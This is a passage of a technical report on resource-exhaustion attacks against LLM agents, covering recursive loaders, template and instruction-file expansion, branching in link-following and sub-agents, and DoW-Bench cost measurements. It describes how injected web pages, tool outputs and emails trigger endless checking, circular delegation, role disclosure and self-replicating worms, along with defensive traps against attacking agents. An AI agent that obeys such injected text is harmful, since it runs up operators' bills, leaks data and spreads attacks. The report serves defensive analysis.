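Large websites divide their sitemaps into several files and list those in another sitemap. LangChain's sitemap loader followed these lists without checking whether a sitemap referred to itself. According to GitLab's *CVE-2024-2965* (2024), a sitemap that did so made the loader call itself until it exceeded Python's recursion limit and crashed the process. The repeated calls could also tie up network connections. The fault affects versions of the langchain-community package below 0.2.5.

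LlamaIndex fixed the same function twice in its KnowledgeBaseWebReader, which collects articles from help sites. *CVE-2024-12910* (2025), published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes endless recursion when an address under the attacker's control contained the site's root address. LlamaIndex released a fix in December 2024. The reader also had a maximum crawl depth setting, but GitLab's *CVE-2025-1752* (2025) reports that the function did not properly apply it, so an attacker could still exhaust the recursion limit. A second fix followed in February 2025. According to Miggo's *CVE-2025-1752*, the function now tracks its current depth and stops at the maximum.

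A crawler needs to remember which addresses it has visited, to avoid cycles, and to limit its depth, but even with both checks it can download too many pages. A website that generates pages on request can invent a new address for every link. If every page links to ten new ones, a crawl limited to five levels below the first page still downloads 111,111 pages. At Anthropic's average of 2,500 tokens per page, the host would have about 278 million tokens to index. A limit of 50 pages for the whole crawl would keep this to 125,000 tokens.

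In March 2026 LlamaIndex added rate limiters for calls to language and embedding models, including one with strict per-minute limits. These slow the crawl and give an operator more time to notice the spending, but they do not reduce the total cost if nobody stops the crawl, because it can still send every page to the embedding model.

### Untrusted values and untrusted templates

After the host has extracted the text, it usually places it in a template. A developer might write a standard request with one gap for the user's question and another for a web page. The template engine, which is the program that fills the gaps, copies both texts into place. If the template has no loops, the length of the result is

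L = t + Σ cᵢ × vᵢ

where t is the length of the developer's fixed text, vᵢ is the length of value i and cᵢ is the number of times the template uses that value. An attacker who writes the web page controls only its length. If the template inserts the page twice, a page of 125,000 tokens adds 250,000 tokens, and a page twice as long adds twice as many.

Such an attacker cannot add a loop. A web page may contain text that looks like a loop in the template language, but the engine copies it into the prompt without executing it. Only the developer's loops run, but they can still make the prompt very long if they process a list whose length the attacker controls. Suppose a template prints every pair of search results. With n results of v tokens each, it produces n(n − 1) × v tokens, which is 225,000 for ten results of 2,500 tokens and 950,000 for twenty. The growth is quadratic because the developer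 chose to compare pairs, and the content of the results cannot make it faster than that.

An attacker who supplies the template can choose its loops and how many times they run. Jinja, a widely used template language for Python, has a sandbox mode that limits a single range to 100,000 numbers, but the body of two nested loops over such ranges still runs ten billion times.

Developers can accidentally erase the distinction between a template and the values inserted into it. If a program adds a web page to the template before running the engine, the engine treats the page as part of the template and executes any loops in it. The same thing happens if the program runs its finished prompt through the engine again. Developers can prevent both errors by passing outside text only as a value and filling the template once.

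The best-documented case of an untrusted template concerns vLLM, free software for running language models on one's own servers. A Jinja template converts the conversation history into the single text that a chat model needs, according to Kodem Security's *CVE-2025-61620*. vLLM let clients send their own template with a request. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-61620* (2025), a client could use such a template to exhaust the server's processor or memory and cause an outage. The client could also place the template inside a second parameter, which holds template settings, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2013* (2026). Blocking only the first parameter would therefore not have prevented the attack.

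The fault affects versions from 0.5.1 up to 0.11.0, which fixes it. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-61620* rates it as moderate because the attacker needs authenticated access or some way to supply templates. The author of a web page normally has neither, so an attack from a page would work only if the host copied text from it into the request settings, which the host has little reason to do. A model's publisher can supply a template more easily, since open models usually come with a chat template that the server loads with them. Operators should therefore use templates they have checked and ignore those that arrive with requests.

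Values can also be dangerous if the software uses them as settings. GitLab's *CVE-2025-62426* (2025) describes a second fault in vLLM, in which the server used a client's template settings before checking them against the template. Even without a malicious template, certain settings could block the server for long periods and delay everyone else's requests. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2012* (2026) notes that any authenticated user could do this, and suggests keeping the settings in one bundle and unpacking them only after the check.

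### Imports between instruction files

Many coding agents start work on a project by looking for instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that describe how to build the software or which conventions to follow. Some hosts let one instruction file import another by path, and they replace the reference with the imported file's contents. This is another case of nested expansion, and it happens before the model reads anything. To exploit it, an attacker needs to get files into a project that the victim opens with an agent. Like the author of a skill file, the attacker benefits because the host treats the text as guidance.

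Suppose a project contains five small instruction files. The last has 20 tokens, and each of the other four imports the next one ten times. If the host follows every import, it produces 20 × 10⁴, or 200,000 tokens. Instructions usually stay in the context for the whole session, so the operator pays for them in every call. Over 50 calls on Opus 5.5, they would cost $40 without caching. If the host caches them on the first call and reads them from the cache in the other 49, the cost falls to about $3.

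A depth limit of five and a check for cycles would both let these files through. So would a size limit on each file, since the largest has only a few hundred characters. The host can prevent the multiplication by including each file only once per session, however often other files refer to it. The assembled text then cannot be longer than the files' combined length. An attacker could still add one very long file, so the host also needs a limit on the total length. Both settings are worth looking for when choosing a coding agent.

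The host must also handle instructions that exceed the limit. Cutting off the end may remove the operator's rules and leave the attacker's text in place. It is safer to load the operator's rules first and to reject the project's instructions with a message to the user.

### Limiting size before tokenization

Security advisories do not reliably identify the loaders that waste tokens. GitLab rates the sitemap fault 7.5 out of 10 and the JSON fault 6.5 on CVSS, a common severity scale. Both scores reflect only the loss of availability. CVSS also covers whether an attacker can read or change data, but it has no category for the victim's bill. A loader that turns a small file into 200,000 tokens and keeps running may never receive an advisory, so operators cannot rely on updates alone.

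A host can limit the size of the text without knowing how a file produced it. Most current tokenizers build each token from one or more bytes, so a text of 100,000 bytes contains at most 100,000 tokens, and usually about 25,000 if it is in English. The host can count bytes as the text arrives from the loader, stop at the limit, and pass only the accepted text to the tokenizer. It should count again after filling the template, because the template may insert the same text several times.

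This limit comes too late for a PDF that exhausts memory before it yields any text. The host can run the loader in a separate process with its own memory and time limits, so that the operating system ends only that process if it exceeds them and the agent can continue without the document. The host should state in the tool result that it rejected or shortened the file.

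## Agents that follow references and start other agents

A size limit on each document does not limit how many documents an agent opens. One supplier's page in the warranty run may refer to a list of exclusions on another page, which may refer to a separate sheet for every product. A parser replaces every reference because the format's rules require it, but an agent's model reads the page and decides whether the next reference is worth a call. The host can't simply forbid the agent from following references, since the user may need to know the exclusions.

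### How many items one item leads to

Suppose each item the agent deals with leads it, on average, to m further items. An item can be a page, a fact to check or a part of a task. The first item then leads to m items in the next generation, m² in the one after that, and so on. If m is below 1, the expected total is

T = 1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m)

At m = 0.8, the agent processes five items on average, including the first. At m = 1 or more, the expected total grows without limit. The table shows the expected total through a given generation.

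| m | Generation 5 | Generation 10 | Generation 20 | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 1 | 6 | 11 | 21 | No limit |
| 1.2 | 9.9 | 32 | 225 | No limit |
| 2 | 63 | 2,047 | 2,097,151 | No limit |

For links, m is the average number the agent follows per page, so a page with 50 links, each followed with a probability of 2%, has an m of 1. Small changes in m matter most when it is close to 1. Raising m from 0.8 to 0.95 increases the expected total from 5 to 20, so an attacker doesn't need text that persuades the agent every time.

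If each of the four pages in the warranty run starts a series with m = 0.8, the agent reads 20 pages on average. A run with exactly 20 pages costs $2.61 on Opus 5.5 without caching, compared with the usual $0.20. The cost grows faster than the number of pages because the host keeps resending the earlier ones.

The average bill is higher still, because the number of pages varies and long runs cost disproportionately more. If the number of further pages follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, the average bill is about $4.77. Under the same assumption, dangerous settings are also hard to notice. At m = 1.2, a series that starts from one page still ends by itself about 69% of the time, so an operator who tries a suspicious page a few times may see nothing unusual.

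### What the calculation leaves out

Once an agent has found the warranty terms its task requires, it has less reason to open another page, so m should fall over the course of most runs. But m can also rise if one page changes the agent's understanding of the task and so affects every later decision. The formula covers neither case because it assumes that each decision is independent.

Many references lead to pages that the agent has already read. If the host keeps a record of visited addresses, as a crawler should, only new pages count towards m, though a website can keep generating new pages.

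A single agent also runs out of context. At 2,700 tokens for each page and request, a 200,000-token context is full after about 70 pages. Hosts that summarise or drop old text remove this limit, and agents can avoid it by passing work to sub-agents.

### Pages that call for more checking

A request to verify a claim elsewhere can raise m without looking like an attack, because it resembles good research practice. In *LoopTrap*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested ten kinds of text meant to convince an agent that its task was unfinished. Two of them use references. One calls for checks of earlier checks, and the other presents two facts as prerequisites for each other. In their threat model, the attacker prepares content that the agent will retrieve, knows the type of task, and cannot adapt the text during the run.

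They tested eight models on 60 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing and work with files, and ran each combination five times. Averaged over the models, agents took 2.1 times as many steps with the demand for repeated checks as they did without injected text, and 2.0 times as many with the circular prerequisites. Grok-4 took 3.9 and 3.6 times as many steps, respectively, while Kimi K2 Thinking took slightly fewer than usual in both cases.

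Both texts describe work that never ends, but the agents usually stopped. If each ordinary step counts as a first item, an average factor of two corresponds to an m of only 0.5. The experiment used simulated tools that generated plausible results for the task. This made the comparison cleaner but left out the dead links and login pages that would interrupt a real search.

An operator can also raise m by asking the agent to be careful. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) examines search agents that encounter pages of false evidence controlled by an attacker, who wants a wrong answer rather than a higher bill. Under the same attacks, agents given a defensive prompt made 1.82 more tool calls per query and used 24.5% more tokens on average than with the ordinary prompt. Token use rose by 52% for Claude Opus 4.8 but only 8.6% for GLM-5.2, and the extra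 work did not always bring a matching gain in accuracy.

The same experiment limited each agent to ten rounds of decisions, but GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 14.85 calls with the defensive prompt because one round can contain several calls. A host that limits only the rounds therefore does not cap the number of pages an agent can fetch.

### Tasks divided among sub-agents

If every agent starts b sub-agents and the host allows d levels below the first agent, the total number of agents is

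A = 1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ

If each agent starts four sub-agents, there are 5 agents in total after one level, 21 after two and 85 after three. If each run costs as much as the ordinary warranty run, the total cost is $0.98, $4.12 or $16.66. A document that contains no instruction to start sub-agents can still influence b, the number each agent starts, when an agent divides its work according to what it finds. For example, a file that lists 200 suppliers may lead to 200 sub-agents.

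Dividing a task among sub-agents can also save money. One agent that reads 20 pages in turn processes 630,000 input tokens. Twenty sub-agents that read one page each process 174,000 in total, plus a few thousand for the agent that collects their answers, because no sub-agent has the other pages in its context. But the fresh contexts also remove the natural stopping point described above. The parent receives only short results, so its context may look small while the total bill becomes large.

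Extra levels of calls can use a lot of resources even without an attacker. Recursive language models are a method for handling very long texts. The host stores the text in a programming environment, and the model writes code to search it and to call further models on parts of it. In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) reproduced the method with two open models and added a second level of calls. The table shows the results for DeepSeek v3.2 on a simple task, finding one phrase in a long text.

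| Levels of further calls | Average time | Correct answers | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 s | 100% | Far fewer than with one level |
| One | 89.3 s | 85% | 25,200 |
| Two | 344.5 s | 70% | 20,100 |

Two levels took about 96 times as long as the plain model. They used fewer tokens than one level, which Wang attributes to runs that failed early or became stuck in series of small calls. In one run on a harder task, the model spent 741.5 seconds producing 11,715 tokens, with much of that time spent checking answers it already had. A token budget would be slow to stop such a run, so a host also needs a time limit.

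On that harder task, which requires the model to classify and count entries throughout the text, one level of further calls raised DeepSeek's score from 0% to 42.1%, but adding a second level lowered it to 33.7%. Kimi K2 scored 86.6% without further calls and did worse with them. Wang ran each condition only once on 20 samples, so the exact scores are uncertain, but the differences in time are too large to be explained by the choice of samples.

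The original version of the method allows one level of calls by default, so the models that the first model calls cannot start others. This prevents the number of agents from growing with each generation, but it does not limit how many calls the first model makes. As with nested definitions, a depth limit has to be combined with a limit on the total, in this case the number of sub-agents in the whole run.

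### Delegation in a circle

Web pages alone can make two agents pass a task back and forth. In *From Monoliths to Swarms*, Malla and Siby (2026) built a team of agents with CrewAI, a free framework, and gave each agent a speciality such as shopping or research. The attacker in their study controls web pages but cannot change the agents, their tools or their instructions.

In the test, a user wants to read customer reviews before buying a product. The shopping agent follows a link to the attacker's first page, which contains instructions to state its role and involve a second agent. The shopping agent reveals its role and delegates the task to the research agent. The attacker's second page contains instructions for the research agent to hand part of the work back to the shopping agent. CrewAI treats a delegation as a tool call that is complete only when the other agent answers. The shopping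 agent makes another call while it is still waiting for its first answer. The model's provider rejects the unfinished sequence, and the run crashes.

Malla and Siby ran 12 trials for each model under each of three conditions. The table shows how often runs crashed this way.

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Added security instructions | Added planning step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 8% | 100% |
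| GPT-5.2 | 83% | 67% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 42% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Security instructions nearly solved the problem for one model but helped the two GPT models only slightly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned the user in 92% of runs and never reached the second page. But it gave its role to the first page in every run without the added security instructions, so an attack with a less obvious second page might have worked. The GPT models never warned the user, whether or not the attack succeeded.

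The experiment shows that an outsider's pages can start a circular delegation, but Malla and Siby counted a crash as the harm, and a crash after two delegations uses few resources. In a host that could keep both delegations open, the circle might continue until it reached a limit, but the test does not measure the resources this would use. The attack also depends on a link that the experimenters assumed was already on the shop's page.

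Teams may be easier to mislead because each member sees only part of the history. In another test by the two researchers, an attacker's forum post led agents to upload session data. Security instructions often kept a single agent from opening the post but hardly changed how often a team opened it. The host has access to the whole chain of delegations, so it can refuse any delegation to an agent already waiting further up the chain, without relying on a model to recognise the attack.

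### Spread between agents

Agents that exchange messages can keep each other running even when no parent agent is waiting for a result. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a test in which a chat user told two agents, neither of which the user owned, to answer each other's messages with a thought and a further question. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. Each message led to exactly one other (m = 1), so the total grew linearly. Even if every token had been billed at Opus 5.5's output price, the exchange would have cost $1.20.

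The lasting effects may have mattered more than the tokens used. One agent scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely. The same user had less success with an open-ended request that the agents compare their projects, and that exchange ended on its own after about six minutes. Long exchanges are also easy to misjudge. Before these tests, the owner had shut down one agent, alarmed by a conversation that seemed endless, but a person had been prompting the agents every few messages.

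Group channels can multiply messages. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), a catalogue of threats, describes how one sender can trigger every agent that subscribes to a channel. If 50 agents read a channel and each answers a message from another with probability p, each message draws an average of m = 49p replies, which reaches 1 when p is just above 2%. The catalogue does not measure such an attack, but this calculation is a reason to let agents answer only messages addressed to them.

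Corba, an attack on groups of communicating agents, makes each agent repeat a message and pass it to every agent it can reach. In *CORBA*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) gave the message directly to one randomly chosen agent, which is more access than an attacker has who can only write a document. They counted an agent as blocked if it kept producing the response the attack called for, and compared Corba with an older attack that tells agents to repeat their last action and make others do the same.

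In groups of ten agents that shared their chat history, Corba blocked between 30% and 92% of the agents, depending on the model and framework, and the older attack blocked between 31% and 64%. When agents could write only to certain others, as in a chain or a star, Corba blocked 57% to 98% and the older attack 32% to 82%. Corba reached its peak in these arrangements after about four to eight turns. But with five agents running GPT-3.5 in the AutoGen framework, Corba blocked 22%, against 74% for the older attack.

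These figures measure lost availability and were not converted into tokens. The number of agents also limits the growth. Once all ten are blocked, the message cannot spread further, and if each agent answers once per turn, the group wastes ten calls per turn until someone stops it. The models in these tests are now at least a year and a half old, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

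Email connects far more agents than one company's chat system does. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) studied email assistants that store incoming messages and retrieve relevant ones when they write a new email. The attacker only has to send an email containing text that makes the model copy that text into its output, so the next recipient's assistant stores it too. The researchers built these assistants and tested them with real emails from the former energy company Enron.

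An infected assistant infected a new one with about every fifth email it generated. After n emails, m is therefore about n/5, and it passes 1 once the assistant has written more than five emails to people whose assistants are not yet infected. *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), a later version of the study, reports that each client infected 20 new ones within one to three days. At that rate, one infected client would grow to a total of 8,421 after three generations. In practice, m would soon fall because people write repeatedly to the same contacts.

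The text also survived repeated copying. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which reviews the work, the text still both replicated and triggered the harmful action after 20 hops almost every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 64% of the time with Gemini 1.5 Pro, an average loss of about 2% per hop for Gemini. Nobody has observed this worm outside the laboratory. It was designed to steal data and spread messages, but a version meant to waste money would only need to copy itself.

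Copying also makes the worm easy to detect. Cohen and colleagues built a filter that checks whether text from a model's input reappears in its output. It caught every worm in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless cases. A request that each agent rewords before passing it on would presumably be harder for such a filter to catch.

### Traps for crawlers and attacking agents

Defenders can also use endless references. Some website owners respond to crawlers that ignore their rules by serving them generated pages full of links to more generated pages. For a crawler that follows every link, m equals the number of links per page, and only the crawler's own limits can stop it. The owner pays to generate and send the pages, so the text has to be cheap to produce. The site's crawler rules should also exclude these pages, so that crawlers that follow the rules stay out. An agent doing an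 ordinary task may still enter them if its host does not read the rules.

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) describes Mantis, a system that traps agents that break into computers. When an agent breaks into a decoy server controlled by the defender, hidden text directs it to a fake file system, where each folder contains new folders that the server generates on request. The agents in the tests, which ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept going deeper and never tried to turn back. Each folder led to one more, so m was again 1, but this time the chain had no end.

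The defender can raise the cost of each step by listing more folders. Suppose each folder name takes ten tokens and the attacker's host keeps every listing in context. Ten listings of 20 names add 11,000 input tokens over ten calls, or about four cents on Opus 5.5. With 2,000 names per listing, they add 1.1 million tokens, or $4.40. Large files of meaningless text worked less reliably, because an agent had to leave the file server to read them and sometimes moved on to something else.

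Mantis also has an active mode that tries to take over the attacker's machine. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) considers this a form of hacking back and therefore not generally usable. The endless file system avoids that problem because it only answers the intruder's requests.

*Your Token Is Gone* (2026) proposes that defenders also use such tasks against scam systems, by sending them harmless requests that take a lot of computation. The choice of request depends on how the scammer's agents work together. A single agent is made to write, criticise and rewrite the same piece of work. In a hierarchy, the request leads to an audit that sends finished work back to be redone, and in a group of equals, it keeps the agents from reaching agreement. The defender controls only the conversation and must keep the task bounded and free of useful information about the victim.

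CHeaT, a set of defences that Ayzenshteyn and colleagues published in 2025, hides real assets, plants bait and sets traps designed for agents that test systems for weaknesses, according to *Optional Traps* (2026). *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that these methods exploit agents' biases and limited memory. But *Optional Traps* also notes that few studies of deception include a control system with the same security settings and no deception. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of an attacker's failure the trap caused.

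Newer attacking agents may not behave like those that Mantis caught. Developers increasingly train models to resist injected text, and *Say Shibboleth* cites attack agents that can skip hosts they suspect of being decoys. According to *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, however, Prinos and colleagues found in 2026 that agents kept acting on traps they said they had recognised.

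## Retained text that is paid for on every later call

A page can be expensive even if the agent follows none of its links, because the provider charges for retained text again on every later call. The cost of a tool return therefore depends on both its length and when it arrives.

### The total input of a run

Suppose an agent makes N calls, starts with P tokens of context and receives a return of T tokens after every call except the last. The starting context appears in all N calls. The first call contains no returns, the next contains one, and the last contains N − 1. The total input is

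NP + (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)) × T = NP + N(N − 1)T/2

With a starting context of P = 2,000 tokens, tool returns of T = 1,000 tokens each and N = 30 calls, the total is 495,000 input tokens. The starting context accounts for 60,000 of them and the repeated returns for 435,000. The tools sent only 29,000 tokens, so the provider bills each one 15 times on average. A return that arrives after call i appears in N − i later calls. On Opus 5.5 without caching, the first return costs 11.6 cents and the last costs 0.4 cents.

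Doubling the length of the returns raises the total to 930,000 tokens, while doubling the number of calls raises it to 1.89 million. The formula leaves out the model's output, which the host usually retains too. For the warranty run, the formula gives the same 42,000 tokens as the table if T includes the 200-token tool requests.

Ordinary runs show the same tendency in a weaker form. *TurnCost* (Kumar, 2026) analysed 600 published runs of coding agents, with cached input priced at a discount. Cost rose in proportion to the number of calls to the power of 1.23. The number of calls alone explained 84% of the variation in the logarithm of cost, while the average size of tool returns explained 4%. Some of the link between calls and cost is automatic, because cost is a sum over calls, but that does not explain an exponent above 1. The median return was 118 to 286 tokens, depending on the model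 and host, and the most expensive runs had many calls with small returns. The dataset excludes runs that hit their call limit, so very long runs are probably more common in practice.

### What caching changes

Caching lowers the price of repeated text. In the 30-call example, the model still receives 495,000 tokens, but the host pays the storage price for 31,000 of them and the reading price for the other 464,000. On Opus 5.5, this reduces the input cost from $1.98 to $0.25.

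Even with caching, the cost grows faster than the number of calls. The cached input for 300 calls costs $10.53, more than 40 times as much as for 30 calls. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026), which estimates the costs of a large group of agents, derives the same pattern. Caching reduces the part of the bill that grows with the square of the number of calls, but increases the part that grows in proportion to the number of calls, because storing text costs extra.

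The discount depends on how much of the input the cache supplies. Kumar's simulation of a nearly ideal cache supplied 98.6% of the input from the cache, so calculating at full input prices overstated the cost about sevenfold. At 75% of that efficiency, the overstatement fell to 2.4 times. Recorded sessions can come close to the ideal. In *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026), 94.1% of the coding agents' input came from the cache, and each experimental run processed about 186 million tokens, of which only 13 million were new.

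Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Break the Cache*, measured savings of 41% to 80% from caching with web-search agents on four models. Most of the savings came from caching 10,000 tokens of fixed instructions, and caching the search results as well made little difference. These savings may not apply to an attack in which tool returns make up most of the context.

Anthropic charges more for Haiku 5.5 above a threshold of 100,000 tokens. Cached tokens also count towards this threshold, and the increase applies to cache reads too.

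A prompt cache covers a prompt only up to the first token that differs from the stored text. OpenAI places tool definitions before the conversation and advises developers to keep them unchanged. A remote tool server that changed its definitions during a run could therefore make the operator lose the caching discount on everything after them. The host can prevent this by freezing the definitions when the session starts.

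Developers often lose the caching discount by accident. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Silent and Costly*, examined 120 caching faults in ten open-source agents. In 108 cases the agent gave no error, and the only signs were higher cost and longer delays. One agent rebuilt its instructions on every turn, which raised costs by about 75%. An operator who sees only the total bill could mistake such a fault for an attack. The provider's usage figures help distinguish the two. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), the model's provider reported separate costs for uncached input, cache storage, cache reading and output on each call.

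### Six attacks through an accepted tool

Zhang and colleagues built DoW-Bench to measure how far an attacker can exploit retained text. The software runs an agent with a malicious tool and records the tokens and calls in each session. The attacker controlled only the output of an already accepted tool, and each output gave the model a reason to continue. The main experiment had 243 sessions and 1,533 turns across six model families. Some of the models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, date from 2024, so current models may react differently.

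The table groups the six attacks by the quantity they mainly raise. The costs use list prices without a cache discount and cover the 78 sessions with a list price above zero, out of 256 in the main experiment and a small addition to it.

| Attack | Mainly raises | What the tool returns | Priced sessions | Average cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Input | Padding of steady length | 16 | $1.434 | $3.404 |
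| Changing format | Input | Padding that varies in form and length | 14 | $1.182 | $2.994 |
| Escalating | Input | Short text at first, longer text later | 19 | $0.526 | $0.715 |
| Adaptive | Input | Text whose length depends on whether the agent continues | 14 | $0.342 | $1.368 |
| Long answers | Output | Requests for lengthy analysis | 3 | $0.290 | $0.808 |
| Several tools | Number of calls | Referrals from one tool to another | 3 | $0.475 | $1.066 |
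| No attack | – | Ordinary results | 9 | $0.014 | $0.025 |

The median attack session cost $0.715, about 51 times as much as the median session without an attack. Each attack produced at least one session that cost more than the most expensive ordinary one. The differences between attacks are less certain, especially for the two with only three priced sessions each.

Padding blocks of 400 to 1,000 tokens were enough in the direct attack and the one with several tools. In Kumar's ordinary coding runs, the 90th percentile of return length was between 749 and 1,258 tokens, depending on the model and host. A length limit that allowed all of these ordinary returns would probably also allow most of the attacker's.

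### Why the largest ratio is so high

Zhang and colleagues report a maximum amplification factor of 14,293, from a direct attack on Mistral Large. The baseline is the input of the session's first call, and each session opened with a prompt of only two to ten tokens. The highest listed cost was $3.40, about 136 times the $0.025 cost of the most expensive session without an attack.

The formula for total input shows how much the opening prompt matters. Divided by P, it becomes

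ratio = N + N(N − 1)T/(2P)

In the 30-call example with 2,000 tokens of starting context, the total input is 495,000 tokens, and the ratio of total input to starting context is 248. With 20 tokens of starting context, the total input falls to 435,600 tokens, but the ratio rises to 21,780. Many agents start with thousands of tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, so an attack that adds the same amount of text to their runs produces a much lower ratio.

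Sessions without an attack also have high ratios on this measure, as the medians for each model show.

| Model | No attack | Direct | Changing format | Escalating | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36 | 5,778 | 4,205 | 2,428 | 440 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35 | 107 | 140 | 302 | 331 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42 | 40 | 1 | 113 | 119 |
| Mistral Large | 24 | 4,337 | 5,561 | 2,394 | 269 |
| Nemotron 120B | 55 | 3,600 | 3,847 | 3,007 | 1,426 |
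| Qwen 3 235B | 1 | 834 | 617 | 485 | 1,011 |

Under the direct attack, the median was about 160 times the no-attack median for GPT-4o, three times for GPT-4o-mini, and slightly below it for Llama. All nine direct attacks on Llama ended within two turns. Gentler attacks worked better on Llama because they kept the agent going for longer. Results also varied between identical attempts. With the changing-format attack, at least six of eleven Llama sessions ended after one call, but one reached a ratio of 2,437. An operator who sees a model stop in a few tests therefore cannot count on it to stop every time.

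Across all combinations of model and attack in the table, the average ratio correlated with the average number of turns (0.79). Zhang and colleagues also cut 44 recorded attacks short after two, three or four turns. The more vulnerable models' average ratios were about four times as high as the others' in the complete recordings, but only 1.5 times as high in the shortened ones.

A smaller test with caching supports the same conclusion. Attack sessions and ordinary sessions each made four tool calls on two providers, Groq and Mistral. Caching reduced the cost by 50.2% on Mistral, where 57.9% of the input came from the cache, but by only 0.9% on Groq, where 2.0% of the input was cached. On both providers, attack sessions cost between 0.88 and 1.31 times as much as ordinary ones. When the attacker could not prolong the run, the attacks added little to the bill, and an operator could not have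 recognised them by their cost.

### Deleting or compressing earlier returns

The host decides whether a return stays in the context. To measure the cost of retention, Zhang and colleagues ran 12 tasks under three policies. Under full retention, the host kept every return unchanged. Under deletion, it kept the newest return and replaced each older one with a note of its source. Under compression, the host's own code replaced the older returns with short summaries of their facts, without another model call.

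Each task had two versions. In one, every return repeated all the facts so far, so the agent didn't need the older returns. In the other, each return contained a different record that the agent needed for its final answer. There were 144 sessions across two providers, and 143 had complete cost data.

On the tasks with repeated facts, full retention raised the mean cost after the cache discount by 21.2% to 35.9%, depending on the provider and the policy it was compared with. The sessions were short, so the difference was typically only about a hundredth of a cent per session.

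On the tasks that needed earlier results, deletion produced only 2 successes out of 12 on each provider. Compression produced 10 on one and 11 on the other, about as many as full retention, which cost roughly 30% more than compression on these tasks.

Compression reduces tokens proportionally more than it reduces cost. If the host in the 30-call example keeps the newest return in full and shortens each older one to 50 tokens, the total input falls from 495,000 to 109,300 tokens. With caching on Opus 5.5, and provided the host can reuse all the unchanged text, the cost falls only from $0.25 to $0.18, because most of the tokens removed are cheap cached ones. The last call also shrinks from 31,000 tokens to 4,400, which leaves more room in the context and uses less server memory.

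Changing old text can cost more than keeping it. Anthropic's *context editing* describes a feature that replaces the oldest tool results with placeholders. This invalidates the cached text, so Anthropic advises developers to clear enough at once to make it worthwhile. On Opus 5.5, storing a token again costs 25 times as much as reading it from the cache. If the host clears 20,000 tokens and 10,000 later tokens remain, it has to store those 10,000 again, and the change pays for itself only after 12 calls. A host that deletes a little text on every turn may never recover the cost. *Silent and Costly* describes one fault of this kind in OpenClaw, which removed old images after three turns and so kept forcing the provider to rebuild its cache.

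Deleting text does less harm when the agent can retrieve it. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) tested software-engineering agents and found that hiding old tool results was the cheapest method in four of five set-ups. A coding agent can reopen a file, but an agent that depends on a malicious tool would have to ask the attacker for the text again. A host can avoid this by storing the tool's original output and letting the agent search that copy.

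The agent also needs to know that text is missing. In Kumar's collection, agents narrowed the request in 76.9% of their next actions when the host shortened a return and explained how to narrow the request, compared with 44.0% when the host only marked the cut.

### Summaries by rule and by model

A host that compresses text by fixed rules might keep only a product's name, price and warranty period. This compression uses no tokens, always gives the same result for the same input, and is unaffected by instructions in the text. However, the rules have to identify the useful facts, which is easier in a database record than in a web page of free prose. The host also needs to limit the length of each field, or an attacker can put the padding in the fields it keeps.

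A second model can summarise free prose, but the operator pays for it to read the returned text and write the summary. The attacker's text may also affect what this model keeps or how much it writes. An output cap limits the summary's length but cannot guarantee that it is correct.

Kumar derives a rule for when a model's summary saves money. In simplified form, it pays if

remaining calls > (a + bσ) / ((1 − σ) × c)

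where a and b are the summarising model's input and output prices, c is the main model's price for cached input, and σ is the length of the summary divided by the length of the original. The length of the return does not appear, because it affects the size of the gain or loss but not which of the two occurs.

Suppose Opus 5.5 reads a return once, and the host then replaces it with a summary a twentieth as long. If Haiku 5.5 writes the summary, the right-hand side is 0.66, so one remaining call is enough to recover the cost of summarising. If Opus 5.5 writes it in a separate call without caching, the right-hand side is 26.3, so the run needs at least 27 more calls. These figures exclude the cost of the summariser's instructions and of storing changed text again.

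In Kumar's recalculation of the coding runs, cutting returns by a fixed rule cost almost the same as having a cheaper model shorten them, with a difference of at most 0.17 percentage points. When the host shortened almost every return, both methods saved between 11% and 19%. When it shortened only the rare very long ones, they saved almost nothing, and in two of the four combinations of model and host they raised the cost. Because the two methods cost about the same, any advantage of a model's summary has to come from keeping better information. Kumar did not test whether the agents could still complete their tasks.

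Neither kind of summary stops the agent from calling the tool again, so Zhang and colleagues combine compression with limits on size, growth, calls and spending.

### When the attacker controls only a document

The formula for repeated returns assumes that the tool sends new text after every call, but a passive document arrives only once. If the agent reads a document of D tokens after call k in a run of N calls, the document adds D × (N − k) tokens to the run. This total grows in proportion to the number of later calls, not the square of that number. Anthropic gives 25,000 tokens as typical for a large documentation page. Reading one after the first of 30 calls adds 725,000 tokens, which cost $2.90 on Opus 5.5 without caching and about $0.27 with it.

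The attacker controls the document's length, but the number of later calls depends mostly on the task. A retained document therefore costs the most in long sessions, such as when a coding agent works on a task or an assistant answers many questions about an uploaded file. Anthropic also bills retained search results as input again in later turns of a conversation.

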